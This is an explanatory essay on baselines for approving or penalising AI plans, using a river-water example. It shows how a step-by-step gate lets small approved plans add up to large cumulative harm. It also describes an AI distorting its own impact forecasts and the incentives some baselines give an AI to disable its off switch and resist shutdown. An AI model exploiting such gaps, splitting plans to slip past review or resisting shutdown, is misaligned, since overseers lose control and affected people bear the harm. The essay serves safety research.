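# Step-by-step or cumulative baselines for approving AI plans

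## What is an AI plan compared with when it is approved?

When an AI system works under supervision, it proposes a plan, and a person or a rule decides whether to approve it. If the decision depends on how much the plan would change, the reviewer has to compare the world after the plan with some other world, called the *baseline*. The baseline could be the world as it is now, as it was when the AI began work, or as it would be now if nobody had switched the AI on.

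The choice of baseline makes almost no difference for the first plan, because the possible baselines are the same on the first day. They start to differ with the second plan. Each plan that goes ahead changes the world in which the next one is reviewed, so a reviewer who always compares plans with the present is comparing them with something the AI has partly made. A long run of small changes could be approved this way, even though a reviewer using a baseline tied to one date would have stopped it. A baseline tied to one date has its own problems, since the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Anyone who approves changes one at a time, such as a planning office, faces some version of this problem.

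### Who proposes, who checks and who acts

Older writing about AI risk mostly considers a single agent that holds a goal, plans in private and then acts on its plan. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposed splitting up those jobs. Generative models, such as large language models, produce many candidate plans on request, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the candidates. Someone chooses a plan, and separate agents carry it out in increments, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors watch the results and feed them into the next revision. Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures* (2023), specifies that humans choose ("choice is a human function"), with AI supplying the evaluation and explanations. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent restatement, keeps the same arrangement and notes that large human projects already run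 this way.

One model could fill several of these roles under different prompts. Drexler expects the safety benefits to come from the workflow. The proposer has to produce a plan that others can read, because somebody else must carry it out. A task with a budget and a deadline gives a system less reason to gather power than an open-ended goal does. If no single proposal carries high stakes, the workflow can tolerate components that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally blunder. This last benefit depends on how small steps add up, which reviewers can't determine from one step alone.

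Software developers already use something close to this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a plan mode in which the model reads files and writes a plan, and the program blocks edits until the user approves, except in sessions that allow the user to bypass permission checks. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks, among other things, those that go beyond the user's request. The reviewing model trusts the remote repositories (copies of the code on other machines) that were in place when the session began, but not any that the agent adds or redirects during the session. For this one check, the baseline stays at the start of the session, so an agent cannot add a destination in one step and have the reviewer trust it in the next.

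### A proposer with no memory still inherits the past

In *Role Architectures*, Drexler wants each task given to a plan-proposing model to be an independent trial. The model starts from the same fixed parameters each time, with no direct long-term memory, which keeps it focused and predictable. If a task needs stored information, Drexler wants it kept in a form people can audit.

Forgetting removes only the record inside the model, while the effects of earlier plans remain in the world. Suppose a January plan diverted a stream, and a fresh copy of the same model proposes a plan in February. The copy has no record of the January decision, but its map shows the stream's new course, and it takes that course as the way things are. An evaluator that starts fresh each month does the same. Drexler notes a version of this in a footnote to *Role Architectures*, where a company lets its models read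 the internet, people post the models' outputs at addresses those models can reach, and the models end up with a memory outside themselves.

Software agents ordinarily build on earlier work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents whose changes to a codebase persist between interactions, so an agent that takes over through a handoff starts from whatever files the last one left. The study tested, across 365 tasks, what happens when a user wrongly criticizes correct work. Agents damaged work they had just finished more often than work backed by saved evidence. This suggests that a successor reliably inherits the results of earlier decisions, but inherits the reasons for them only if someone wrote those reasons down.

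Formal definitions can also use a baseline that includes the effects of earlier agents. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the state of the world when an agent becomes available. The baseline is the value people would get from then on if nobody deployed the agent, and an agent that does worse has done harm. In the paper's examples, human effort made the starting state good, and a catastrophe is an agent undoing that effort. But if the definition is applied anew to each agent in a series, the starting state for the tenth includes the effects of the first nine.

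### Why anyone wanted to measure impact

The research that gave this subject its vocabulary began with side effects that designers didn't think to forbid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, where the quickest route would knock over a vase. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and no list will include every possible harm. If the objective covers only the box, everything else has a value of zero, so the robot will wreck the rest of the room for even a tiny advantage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects this to the frame problem of early AI research, the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

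*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017, written in 2015) gives the example of an AI told to "cure this person's cancer", a goal compatible with killing her. One can add "and don't kill anyone", but the list of such clauses has to lengthen as the AI gets more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein instead proposed requiring low impact in general, so that an AI with a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, would make a few more paperclips and change little else. One of their proposals describes the world by millions or billions of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI is penalized to the extent that switching it on shifts the probabilities of their values, compared with a world in which it never came on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the start signal passing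 through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

Amodei and colleagues argue that change in itself should count against a plan because the world already reflects human preferences to some degree, so a random disturbance will more often do harm than good. That seems right for a room or a city that people arranged to suit themselves. But when the baseline is simply the present, it can include the results of earlier AI plans, and the argument is a weaker reason for protecting those.

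Some also doubt that impact can be measured without specifying what people care about. A butterfly may alter next year's weather, but nobody wants to penalize it for that. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has done much of the work in this area, conceded on the podcast AXRP that a value-neutral measure is probably never useful. In one example from the interview, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special. Krakovna still argues that a rough heuristic against large effects may be easier to capture than everything humans want, and that a separate term for it would make an AI's objective easier to inspect.

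The underlying problem persists in language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 of them on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this was due to ambiguous requests. When the request was clear, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest, and the benchmark counts breaches of permission without weighing the harm. Each run also starts from its own prepared state, so the figures describe single steps and don't show the effect of a series of them.

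### A river, and the terms it needs

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water, and an AI plans the water supply for the towns along it. Each month the AI proposes one extraction plan, which passes if it lowers the flow by no more than 2% of what the flow would be without that plan. Once a plan passes, its pumps keep running in every later month. For now, rainfall and everyone else's use of the river stay constant, so only the AI's plans change the flow.

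The *state* is a description of the world at one moment, in whatever detail the comparison uses. Here it is a single number, the flow, which is convenient, but a reviewer who looks only at the flow won't notice if a plan poisons the fish. A *plan* is a course of action that the AI submits as one unit for approval. The technical papers mostly consider single actions at successive time steps, and a month's plan here corresponds to one such action.

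Doing nothing is called the *no-op*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In the river example, this means a month with no new extraction, while the pumps from earlier months keep running. In other cases it can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which stopping is not passive.

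In the rule for the river, the baseline is the flow without this month's plan. It could instead have been the 100 units the river carried at the start. The general formula in Lindner and colleagues allows both kinds of baseline, since its baseline can depend either on the starting state and the time elapsed or on the state just before the latest action.

A *deviation measure* turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number. If *b* is the flow without the plan and *f* the flow with it, the river's measure is

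(*b* − *f*) / *b*

and the plan passes when this is 0.02 or less. In the first month *b* is 100, so a plan may take up to 2 units. Richer worlds need more thought. Krakovna and colleagues consider a measure that asks only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their replacement, relative reachability, looks at every possible state *x* and asks how much harder *x* is to reach from the actual state *s* than from the baseline *s′*:

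*d*(*s*; *s′*) = the average over all *x* of max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, gets smaller the more steps the agent needs to reach *x*, and is 0 if it can never get there. Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the number rises with the damage.

### A gate is a different device from a penalty

The 2% rule is an *approval gate*, a pass-or-fail test that a plan must meet before anyone carries it out. Most of the research on side effects studies something else, the *impact penalty*, which is a cost subtracted from the AI's reward at each step in proportion to the deviation. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues the AI receives

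*r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s′*)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* the deviation of the resulting state from its baseline, and β a number that sets how heavily impact counts. Their case for preferring this to a hard constraint rests on an omelette. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable forbids breaking eggs, however much the cook wants the omelette. With a penalty, a large reward can outweigh the cost of the eggs, while the few seconds that the robot would save by walking through a vase cannot outweigh the cost of the vase.

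The penalty and the gate can give different results for the same plan. Suppose the penalty takes 3 points for each percentage point of flow lost, and doing nothing scores zero. A plan worth 5 points that lowers the flow by 1% scores 2, so an AI that maximises its score will choose it over doing nothing. A plan worth 5 points that lowers the flow by 2% scores −1, so the AI will drop it, although the gate would pass both plans. A plan worth 30 points that lowers the flow by 5% scores 15, so the AI will choose it under the penalty, but the gate would refuse it.

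A penalty works through the AI's own objective, so it restrains only a system that actually optimises the penalised reward. A gate can be applied to any proposer, including one whose goals nobody knows, provided somebody can forecast what the plan will do. But a gate treats all harm below its threshold the same. It approves a plan that does 0.1% damage to the river and one that does 1.9%, and nothing discourages a proposer from using the whole allowance every month. A penalty does discourage smaller harms, but a big enough reward can outweigh it. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to prevent this by capping the reward for the task while leaving the penalty uncapped.

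Research on penalties therefore does not apply directly to approval. The best-known failures in that research come from incentives that penalties create. For example, an AI may collect the reward for a job and then undo the work to avoid further penalties. An approval check that reviews each plan once, before it starts, imposes no ongoing penalty, so it would take a separate argument to show whether it leads to the same behaviour.

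## Which baselines can a plan be judged against?

An approval gate can use the baselines from the research on penalties, because a baseline is only a state of the world to compare with. The bad incentives that penalties create may not arise with a gate. The gate on the river could use any of four baselines. In the formulas, *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, after the AI's latest action, and *s′*ₜ is the baseline for that step.

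### The four definitions

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the AI began to act:

*s′*ₜ = *s*₀

The starting-state baseline stays the same however long the AI works. Krakovna and colleagues trace it to research on safe exploration, which is about keeping an agent from getting stuck while it learns by trial and error. Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, and Eysenbach and colleagues in 2017, wanted the agent to remain able to return to where it started. In some of this work, the agent learns a second behaviour just for returning there. A reviewer who uses this baseline needs a good record of the first day but doesn't need to forecast how the world would have gone without the AI.

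The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the AI done nothing since the start:

*s′*ₜ = *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾

The superscript marks the step from which the AI does nothing. Since the world could develop in more than one way, Lindner and colleagues write this baseline as a probability distribution, *T*(*s*ₜ | *s*₀, π). It gives the chance of each state at step *t* if the world starts at *s*₀ and the AI always takes the no-op, under the policy π.

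The idea comes from Armstrong and Levinstein, whose baseline was the world in which the AI never started. Krakovna and colleagues use an AI that is on but always takes the no-op. Lindner and colleagues point out that these baselines differ, since an AI's presence alone can change its surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to seal the AI off so that nobody could see whether it was running and only its decisions could make a difference. They also noticed that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again.

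The baseline for the river is ambiguous in the same way, because without the AI the towns might have left the water alone or hired engineers who took just as much. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 blog post in which the researcher Kosoy proposed comparing an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For the river, that would make the engineers' choices the baseline.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the AI done everything except its latest action:

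*s′*ₜ = *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

Lindner and colleagues write the stepwise inaction baseline as *T*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, π), which applies the same do-nothing policy from the previous state. Alexander Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, compared acting with not acting at each step in a 2018 post, and Krakovna's comment on it used the name "stepwise inaction baseline". Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) then set it out formally in *Conservative Agency*. They argue that the inaction baseline penalizes an AI for the same action again at every later step. The stepwise baseline penalizes the action once and never penalizes doing nothing.

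The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the first three baselines and chooses the stepwise one for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents whose actions an insurer has to price. In that paper, an action has a side effect if it changes the likely state of something listed in the contract, such as a ledger or a production system, compared with a no-op from the same point. The change counts only if the agent can't undo it quickly and cheaply by itself.

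The *previous-state baseline* is the world as it stood just before the latest action:

*s′*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁

The general formula of Lindner and colleagues allows this baseline, but neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues include it among those they compare. Most people would still think of it first, because it compares how things were before with how they are after.

### Two meanings of "the current world"

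A reviewer who promises to judge a plan against the current world could mean either of the last two baselines. The previous-state baseline is a snapshot taken just before the plan. The stepwise baseline is the present world as it would be after the same length of time without the plan. In the river's first two months, only the AI's plans changed the flow, so both baselines gave the same number. They differ as soon as anything else changes the flow.

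A snapshot baseline requires only a forecast of what the plan will do. The stepwise and inaction baselines also require an estimate of what would happen without the plan, which nobody can observe if the plan goes ahead.

In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on both kinds of prediction in six small simulated worlds. The model controls one character. Before each move, it predicts everything that will change until its next turn, including changes it doesn't cause. It also predicts where a proposed plan would lead and what would have followed from a different past action. A program scores the predictions from 0 to 1, giving credit for a change only when the model names both the right variable and its new value.

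DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 0.52 on changes up to the next turn and 0.47 on different past actions, and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.49 and 0.32. On proposed plans, those two and Qwen-3.8 Flash all scored between 0.14 and 0.16, by far the lowest scores. The proposed-plan scores are the most relevant to an approval gate, whichever baseline it uses. These are lightweight models, and stronger ones may well do better.

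An AI that supplies the forecasts itself may also have a reason to distort them. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that an AI penalised for impact, as measured by its own model of the world, has an incentive to distort that model and could come to "believe" that its impact is low. They think this incentive is stronger than the better-known one to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted estimate of impact also frees the AI to pursue its goals in the real world.

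### The third month on the river

Now suppose the weather can change. Each plan's pumps take 2% of whatever water reaches them, so they draw less in a dry month. Two plans have gone ahead and brought the flow from 100 to 98 and then to 96.04. In month three a drought cuts the flow by 10%, and a third plan takes another 2%. The river now carries

100 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 84.7

The measure is still (*b* − *f*) / *b*, with *f* at 84.7. Only *b* depends on the reviewer's choice.

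| Baseline | Flow in the baseline | Measured reduction | Causes included | Reduction with no third plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 15.3% | three plans and the drought | 13.6% |
| Inaction | 90 | 5.9% | three plans | 4.0% |
| Previous state | 96.0 | 11.8% | third plan and the drought | 10% |
| Stepwise inaction | 86.4 | 2% | third plan | 0% |

With a limit of 2%, the plan passes only under the stepwise baseline. This isn't yet an argument against the other three, because a month with no new plan would also fail under each of them, as the last column shows. The failure is mostly due to the drought under the starting-state and previous-state baselines, and to the two plans already approved under the inaction baseline. A limit on the inaction baseline therefore has to cover all the AI's plans together. A total limit of 5%, for example, would have allowed the first two plans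 and rejected the third, with or without a drought.

The snapshot can also be too lenient. If wet weather had raised the flow by 10% in month three, the river would have carried more water after the third plan than before it, and even a plan taking almost 11% of the river would have passed the 2% test. The inaction and stepwise figures would have been 5.9% and 2% in either case, because both leave out changes that the AI didn't cause.

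That is a good reason to prefer them for judging what the AI did, but a weaker one for judging whether the river can take any more. Fish respond to the whole 15.3%, whoever caused it, and a plan that is harmless when the river is full may cause harm when it is low.

The stepwise figure also depends on what counts as one step. Naiff and Goel observe that if an AI commits to a course of action over some period, comparing it with doing nothing over that period gives an inaction baseline that starts when the period does. If the AI had submitted its three months of pumping as one quarterly plan, the stepwise baseline would have been 90 and the reduction 5.9%, whereas submitting the same pumping a month at a time gives a reduction of 2% for each month.

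One penalty avoids this dependence. According to Naiff and Goel, Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022 to penalize an agent at each step for the growth in its distance from the baseline. Ignoring the formula's discount on later steps, the third plan's total penalty against the inaction baseline would be 5.9 − 4.0, or about 1.9 percentage points. The penalties for each step add up to the final distance, so the total doesn't depend on how the AI divides the work.

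### How the world came to suit people

Turner and colleagues tie the choice of baseline to the reason for protecting the existing world. They imagine designers who give an AI a goal, watch it go wrong and then correct the goal. Until then, the AI should stay able to pursue the corrected goal, which nobody has written down yet. The AI's surroundings already suit that goal to some extent, and each baseline corresponds to a different explanation of why.

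Using the starting-state baseline means assuming that the world was in good order when the AI began and that this order should be preserved. In the river example, the towns built their mills and canals for 100 units. The inaction baseline fits the view that existing processes keep things in order if the AI leaves them alone. The drought then belongs in the baseline, because the towns have lived through droughts before and have their own ways of rationing water.

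Using the stepwise baseline means assuming that the people and processes around the AI keep adjusting to whatever it does. For example, after the first plan changes a river, farmers switch to crops that need less water and a town moves its intake pipe, so by month three people have arranged their lives around the river as the AI left it. Turner and colleagues say they chose this baseline partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans.

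This last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. It can hold when a change is small and there is plenty of time to adjust, but a month is hardly long enough to move a pipe, and a fish population may not adjust at all. People can also adapt to a loss without accepting it. If the farmers changed crops because they had no choice, a reviewer who uses the river's current state as the baseline leaves their loss out of the comparison.

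Turner and colleagues don't list the previous-state baseline. By the same reasoning, it would correspond to the view that everything was in order last month and that any change since, whoever caused it, is a disturbance. That view is hard to believe for a river, because rivers change with the seasons.

### Measuring the gap when the world is more than one number

For worlds richer than the river's, the field has two main deviation measures. One is relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability inside it as follows:

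*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a number up to 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ at 1, every state the agent can be sure of reaching has a reachability of 1 however far away it is, so only irreversible changes register.

With γ at 1, the measure puts the AI's extraction from the river at zero in every month, because an AI that can shut its own pumps can always give back the water it took. But the towns can't shut the pumps. Both main measures depend on what the agent can still bring about, which is a poor stand-in for what other people can still do. Naiff and Goel add that this leaves a loophole, since a limit on how much ability the agent may gain does not apply to a helper it builds or a person it persuades to act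 for it.

Attainable utility, the measure in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of goals, each with its own reward. For goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the AI could collect if it took action *a* now and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty for an action is

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

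The formula uses a stepwise baseline because it compares each action with doing nothing in the same state. Suppose the goals are irrigating fields, turning a mill and floating barges, and that after a no-op the AI could score 10, 6 and 4 on them. If building a small dam would change these scores to 9, 6 and 5, the changes total 2, and dividing by the no-op total of 20 gives a penalty of 0.1. The goals don't have to be the right ones. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in their small test worlds. Their explanation is that being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve others.

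Krakovna and colleagues put both measures into one form:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = Σₓ *w*ₓ · *f*(*V*ₓ(*s′*) − *V*ₓ(*s*))

Each *x* is something worth having, *V*ₓ(*s*) is how much of it the agent can get from state *s*, and *w*ₓ is a weight. In relative reachability, each *x* is a state to reach and *f* ignores gains. In attainable utility, each *x* is a goal and *f* counts gains and losses alike. If *f* counted only losses, the dam would score 0.05.

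### Why a snapshot favours staying switched on

Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses, even though an AI becoming better able to do the right thing is not a problem in itself, because a measure that counted only losses would let an AI resist shutdown without penalty. Suppose the designers are about to switch off an AI that could score 10 on some goal while running and 0 once off. If it does nothing, it ends up at 0. If it disables the switch, it stays at 10, which is a gain compared with doing nothing.

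In a comment on the 2018 post, Krakovna worried that a penalty on gains could push an agent towards worse solutions than safety requires. The off switch in the test world might also be an ordinary obstacle that the agent ought to remove, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

The baseline matters as much as the treatment of gains. Turner objects that the previous-state baseline gives an AI a strong reason to avoid being shut down. Suppose the AI is running and could score 10 just before its designers try to switch it off. Letting them do so counts as a change of 10, and disabling the switch counts as a change of 0. The stepwise baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing, which here leads to shutdown. Accepting shutdown then counts as a change of 0 and resisting as a change of 10, provided that the forecast of doing nothing extends to the shutdown (an *inaction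 rollout*). A reader of the 2018 post asked whether an agent would be penalized more for seizing control from humans or for letting them put it in a box. TurnTrout replied that seizing control would be penalized more, since impact is measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing.

An approval gate has the same problem if the reviewer compares the AI's abilities after a plan with its abilities just before. A plan to disable the off switch passes because it leaves those abilities unchanged, while a plan to cooperate with the shutdown fails. A separate rule about off switches would fix that case, but the same comparison would also approve a plan to stop the towns from closing an old reservoir, because the reservoir already existed before the plan.

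## Can changes that each pass add up to one that would fail?

The third plan on the river measured as a 2% cut against the stepwise baseline because the comparison left out the two plans before it. The same happens in every later month, so a gate with this baseline can keep approving 2% cuts for as long as the AI proposes them. Whether the reviewer would have refused the combined cut depends on four premises, each of which can be false.

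### The argument

1. The reviewer tests each plan alone, and it passes if it changes the world by no more than some amount *e*.
2. The test keeps no record, so earlier approvals use up none of the allowance for later ones.
3. Effects persist. What one plan changes stays changed while later plans go ahead.
4. Effects point the same way.

If all four hold, *T* plans can move the world by

*T* × *e*

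and whatever total *L* the reviewer would have refused, more than *L*/*e* approved plans will exceed it. Suppose the river's rule allowed 2 of the original 100 units each month, instead of 2% of the current flow. Fifty plans would empty the river, and every approval would have followed the rule. A large total change made of steps that each passed the gate is called *cumulative drift*.

*SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper about AI agents that use software tools, defines a similar problem for sequences of actions, where each action counts as safe in its immediate context but the sequence violates a safety property. The actions needn't be similar or push in one direction, so the definition also covers harms from combining two unlike steps.

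The first premise is false if the reviewer asks for plans in bundles, like the quarterly pumping plan that measured 5.9%. The second premise is false if the reviewer judges plans one at a time but keeps a running total, as a bank does with an overdraft. That record has to last as long as the effects do, and a software agent's record may not. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work for long periods, describes how compressing an agent's memory can drop its original safety constraints. Compression keeps what is relevant to the task, and a constraint that never comes up isn't relevant until the agent breaks it. A running total in the agent's own notes could be lost in the same way.

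### Thirty-five months on the river

Suppose the AI proposes a plan every month for 35 months, and each plan takes 2% of the water that reaches its pumps. The drought in month three again cuts the flow by 10%, and it never ends. One gate applies the 2% limit against the stepwise inaction baseline. The other two limit the total reduction to 20%, an arbitrary figure, with one measuring it against the inaction baseline and the other against the starting state.

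| Gate | Plans passed | Final flow | Reduction due to the AI | Reduction since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per plan, stepwise inaction | 35 | 44.4 | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| 20% in total, inaction | 11 | 72.1 | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| 20% in total, starting state | 5 | 81.4 | 9.6% | 18.6% |

The stepwise gate passes every plan and leaves about 44 units. The 35th plan takes the AI's share past half of the river, but its review shows the same 2% reduction as the first. The amount of water each plan takes even falls, from 2 units for the first to 0.9 for the last.

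Each plan takes a share of what is left, so the total loss is 50.7%, not the 70% that *T* × *e* would give. The loss slows but never stops, and after 114 plans the AI has taken more than nine-tenths of the water that would otherwise be there. When the steps are increases, compounding makes the total larger than *T* × *e*. An AI that asks each month for a 2% rise in its spending limit has doubled the limit after 35 approvals, a rise of 100% rather than 70%.

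Both caps stop the drift. The cap against the inaction baseline allows 11 plans with or without the drought. The cap against the starting state would also allow 11 in normal weather, but here the drought uses up half the allowance, so the sixth plan fails.

### Effects that fade, and effects that grow

The pumps on the river keep running for ever, which makes the third premise true by construction. Suppose instead that only a fraction ρ of each effect survives into the next month. The total then never exceeds

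*e* / (1 − ρ)

however many plans go ahead. If each plan has an effect of 2 points and half of it survives, the total stays below 4 points. If nine-tenths survives, the limit is 20 points. A reviewer can also force effects to end. If every pumping licence lapsed after twelve months, no more than 12 would ever run at once, and the AI's reduction could not go above 21.5%, even with the stepwise gate.

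A restoring force gives the same kind of ceiling. If something pulls the world back each month by a fraction *k* of its distance from normal, the total settles at *e*/*k*. But many restoring forces work only within a range. Take a fish stock that would number 100 if nobody fished, and suppose it grows each year by

0.2 × *x* × (1 − *x*/100)

where *x* is its current size. This growth is greatest when the stock is at 50, where it comes to 5 fish a year. Each plan adds a boat that catches one fish a year. With one boat the stock settles at about 95, and with two, three, four and five boats at about 89, 82, 72 and 50. A sixth boat takes the catch above anything the stock can replace, and the fish die out. Yet in its first year the sixth boat removes one fish, exactly as the first boat did. A gate that forecasts only a year ahead would pass all six.

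Effects can also grow. If each effect grows by 10% a month, the effects of 35 monthly plans add up to 271 times *e*, not 35 times. So *T* × *e* is not the worst case unless *e* already includes future growth, and in some environments nobody can forecast that growth. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an environment is highly sensitive to small disturbances, even an ordinary action such as moving about leaves it in a state very different from the baseline. An impact penalty will then either stop the AI from doing anything or, if its weight is turned down, fail to separate real damage from noise. A gate has a similar problem, because a threshold low enough to matter would refuse almost every plan.

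### Steps in random directions

Persistent effects add up more slowly when they don't all point the same way. After 100 steps of one unit each in a single direction, the world is 100 units from where it began. If each step is equally likely to go forward or back, the world is typically about 10 units away. This is because, from any position *x*, the average of (*x* + 1)² and (*x* − 1)² is *x*² + 1, so each step adds 1 to the expected squared distance. After 100 steps, the expected squared distance is 100, and its square root is 10.

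Steps in random directions therefore still drift from the starting point, but much more slowly. Steps of 2 points add up to a 20-point change after 10 steps if they all go in the same direction, and typically after about 100 if their directions are random.

A small bias is enough to restore the original argument. If 55 steps in every 100 go one way and 45 the other, the bias contributes 10 units after 100 steps, about as much as chance does. After 10,000 steps, the bias contributes 1,000 units and chance only about 100.

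AI plans are probably biased in one direction. For example, a water planner's plans take water out because towns ask it for water. Using a fresh copy of the model each month, as Drexler recommends, removes its memory of earlier plans but not this bias, because every copy has the same parameters and probably gets a similar request. A proposer that aims for more change than the gate allows has a further reason to lean one way, and it will use the whole allowance each time.

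Some harms add up even when the changes don't all push in the same direction. If every approved plan carries a 1% chance of a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 35 plans is about 30%. *The Horizon Gap* describes how small error rates at each step compound in the same way as agents run for longer. But the survey also covers Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and performance there didn't decline smoothly. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear link to the model's working memory filling up. An average error rate per step would therefore be a poor guide to any single run.

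### Harms past a threshold, and harms from combinations

Suppose salmon need a flow of at least 50 units to get upstream. In the lasting drought, the 29th plan leaves 50.1 units and the 30th leaves 49.1. Both plans cut the flow by 2%, so a gate that measures flow passes both. A gate that measures the effect on salmon would pass the first 29 plans and refuse the 30th, even with the stepwise baseline.

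This is a point in favour of judging step by step. When harm arrives all at once, the step that causes it stands out, if the reviewer measures the right thing and forecasts far enough ahead. But by then the river is already close to the threshold. At 50.1 units, a slightly drier summer would cause the harm that the gate prevented by rejecting the 30th plan, even though the first 29 plans all passed review.

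The main example in *SafetyDrift* has only two steps. An agent can safely read an internal document or send an email, but if the document contains credentials, reading it and then sending an email can leak them. *SafetyDrift* argues that a monitor that evaluates each step separately fundamentally cannot detect this, because the violation lies in the sequence. Adding up the step scores wouldn't help either, because each step would score zero.

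That seems right for a monitor that doesn't know what the agent has read. But the problem is missing information, and the stepwise baseline would handle the case if the description of the present world included the credentials in the agent's memory. Whether there is a leak depends entirely on the email, so the whole harm belongs to the second step.

A well-informed reviewer can't miss much harm in a short sequence of plans. If nothing else changes between plans and *T* plans together do harm *H*, at least one of them must have added *H*/*T* or more. With two steps, one did at least half the harm, but with 1,000 steps, it is possible that none did more than a thousandth. The agent runs in *SafetyDrift* typically had between 2 and 25 steps, so better information about the state would help a lot there. Slow accumulation is harder to catch, because a stepwise reviewer with perfect information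 would still approve each step.

### A penalty charges for every step

An impact penalty, unlike a gate, puts a price even on small changes, and this changes the argument considerably.

Turner and colleagues describe their penalty as applying to distance traveled. They treat each state as a point whose coordinates are the scores the AI could reach on each auxiliary goal. In the earlier dam example, doing nothing puts the AI at (10, 6, 4) and building the dam puts it at (9, 6, 5), a distance of 2.

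If the world doesn't change when the AI does nothing, the total penalty is the length of the AI's path through this space. Splitting a long move into short ones never makes the path shorter. So, at least before any scaling, an AI can't reduce its total penalty by splitting a big plan into small ones, although that is how it gets a big plan through a gate.

Path length can exceed net displacement, the distance between the start and the end. If the AI builds the dam one month and removes it the next, the path length is 4 and the net displacement is 0. The two are equal only when every step goes in the same direction, as on the river. Without the drought, the 35 plans lower the flow by 50.7 units by either measure.

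A penalty can instead be based on displacement, like the one for increasing the distance from the baseline. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) tested this penalty in grid worlds (small simulated rooms made of squares). It could prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task. Under such a penalty, building the dam and then removing it would add no net penalty.

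Penalizing displacement ignores what happens between the start and the end, such as the harm to a valley flooded for a month. Penalizing path length penalizes the AI again when it repairs its own damage. Displacement seems to be the better measure for drift, since people downstream have to live with the river as it ends up. Path length matters more for an AI that keeps changing things back and forth.

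### When the charges cancel

A charge for every step can turn out to be a charge for displacement in disguise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed this for a variant of attainable utility that uses a single goal, the AI's own task, and penalizes only gains. Let *V*(*s*) be the most reward the AI could still collect from state *s*. At each step the AI pays, in proportion to a fixed weight,

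max(*V*(state after the action) − *V*(state after the no-op), 0)

Now suppose that the world is deterministic and that doing nothing leaves it exactly as it is. The state after the no-op is then just the current state *s*ₜ. Suppose also that the AI never takes an action that leaves it worse placed than doing nothing would. The difference is then never negative, so the "max" has no effect, and the charge becomes

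*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

When these charges are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the ends:

sum of charges = *V*(*s*_T) − *V*(*s*₀)

For example, if the value goes from 10 to 12, 15 and then 19, the charges are 2, 3 and 4. They add up to 9, which is 19 − 10. The charges for a thousand tiny steps from 10 to 19 would also add up to 9.

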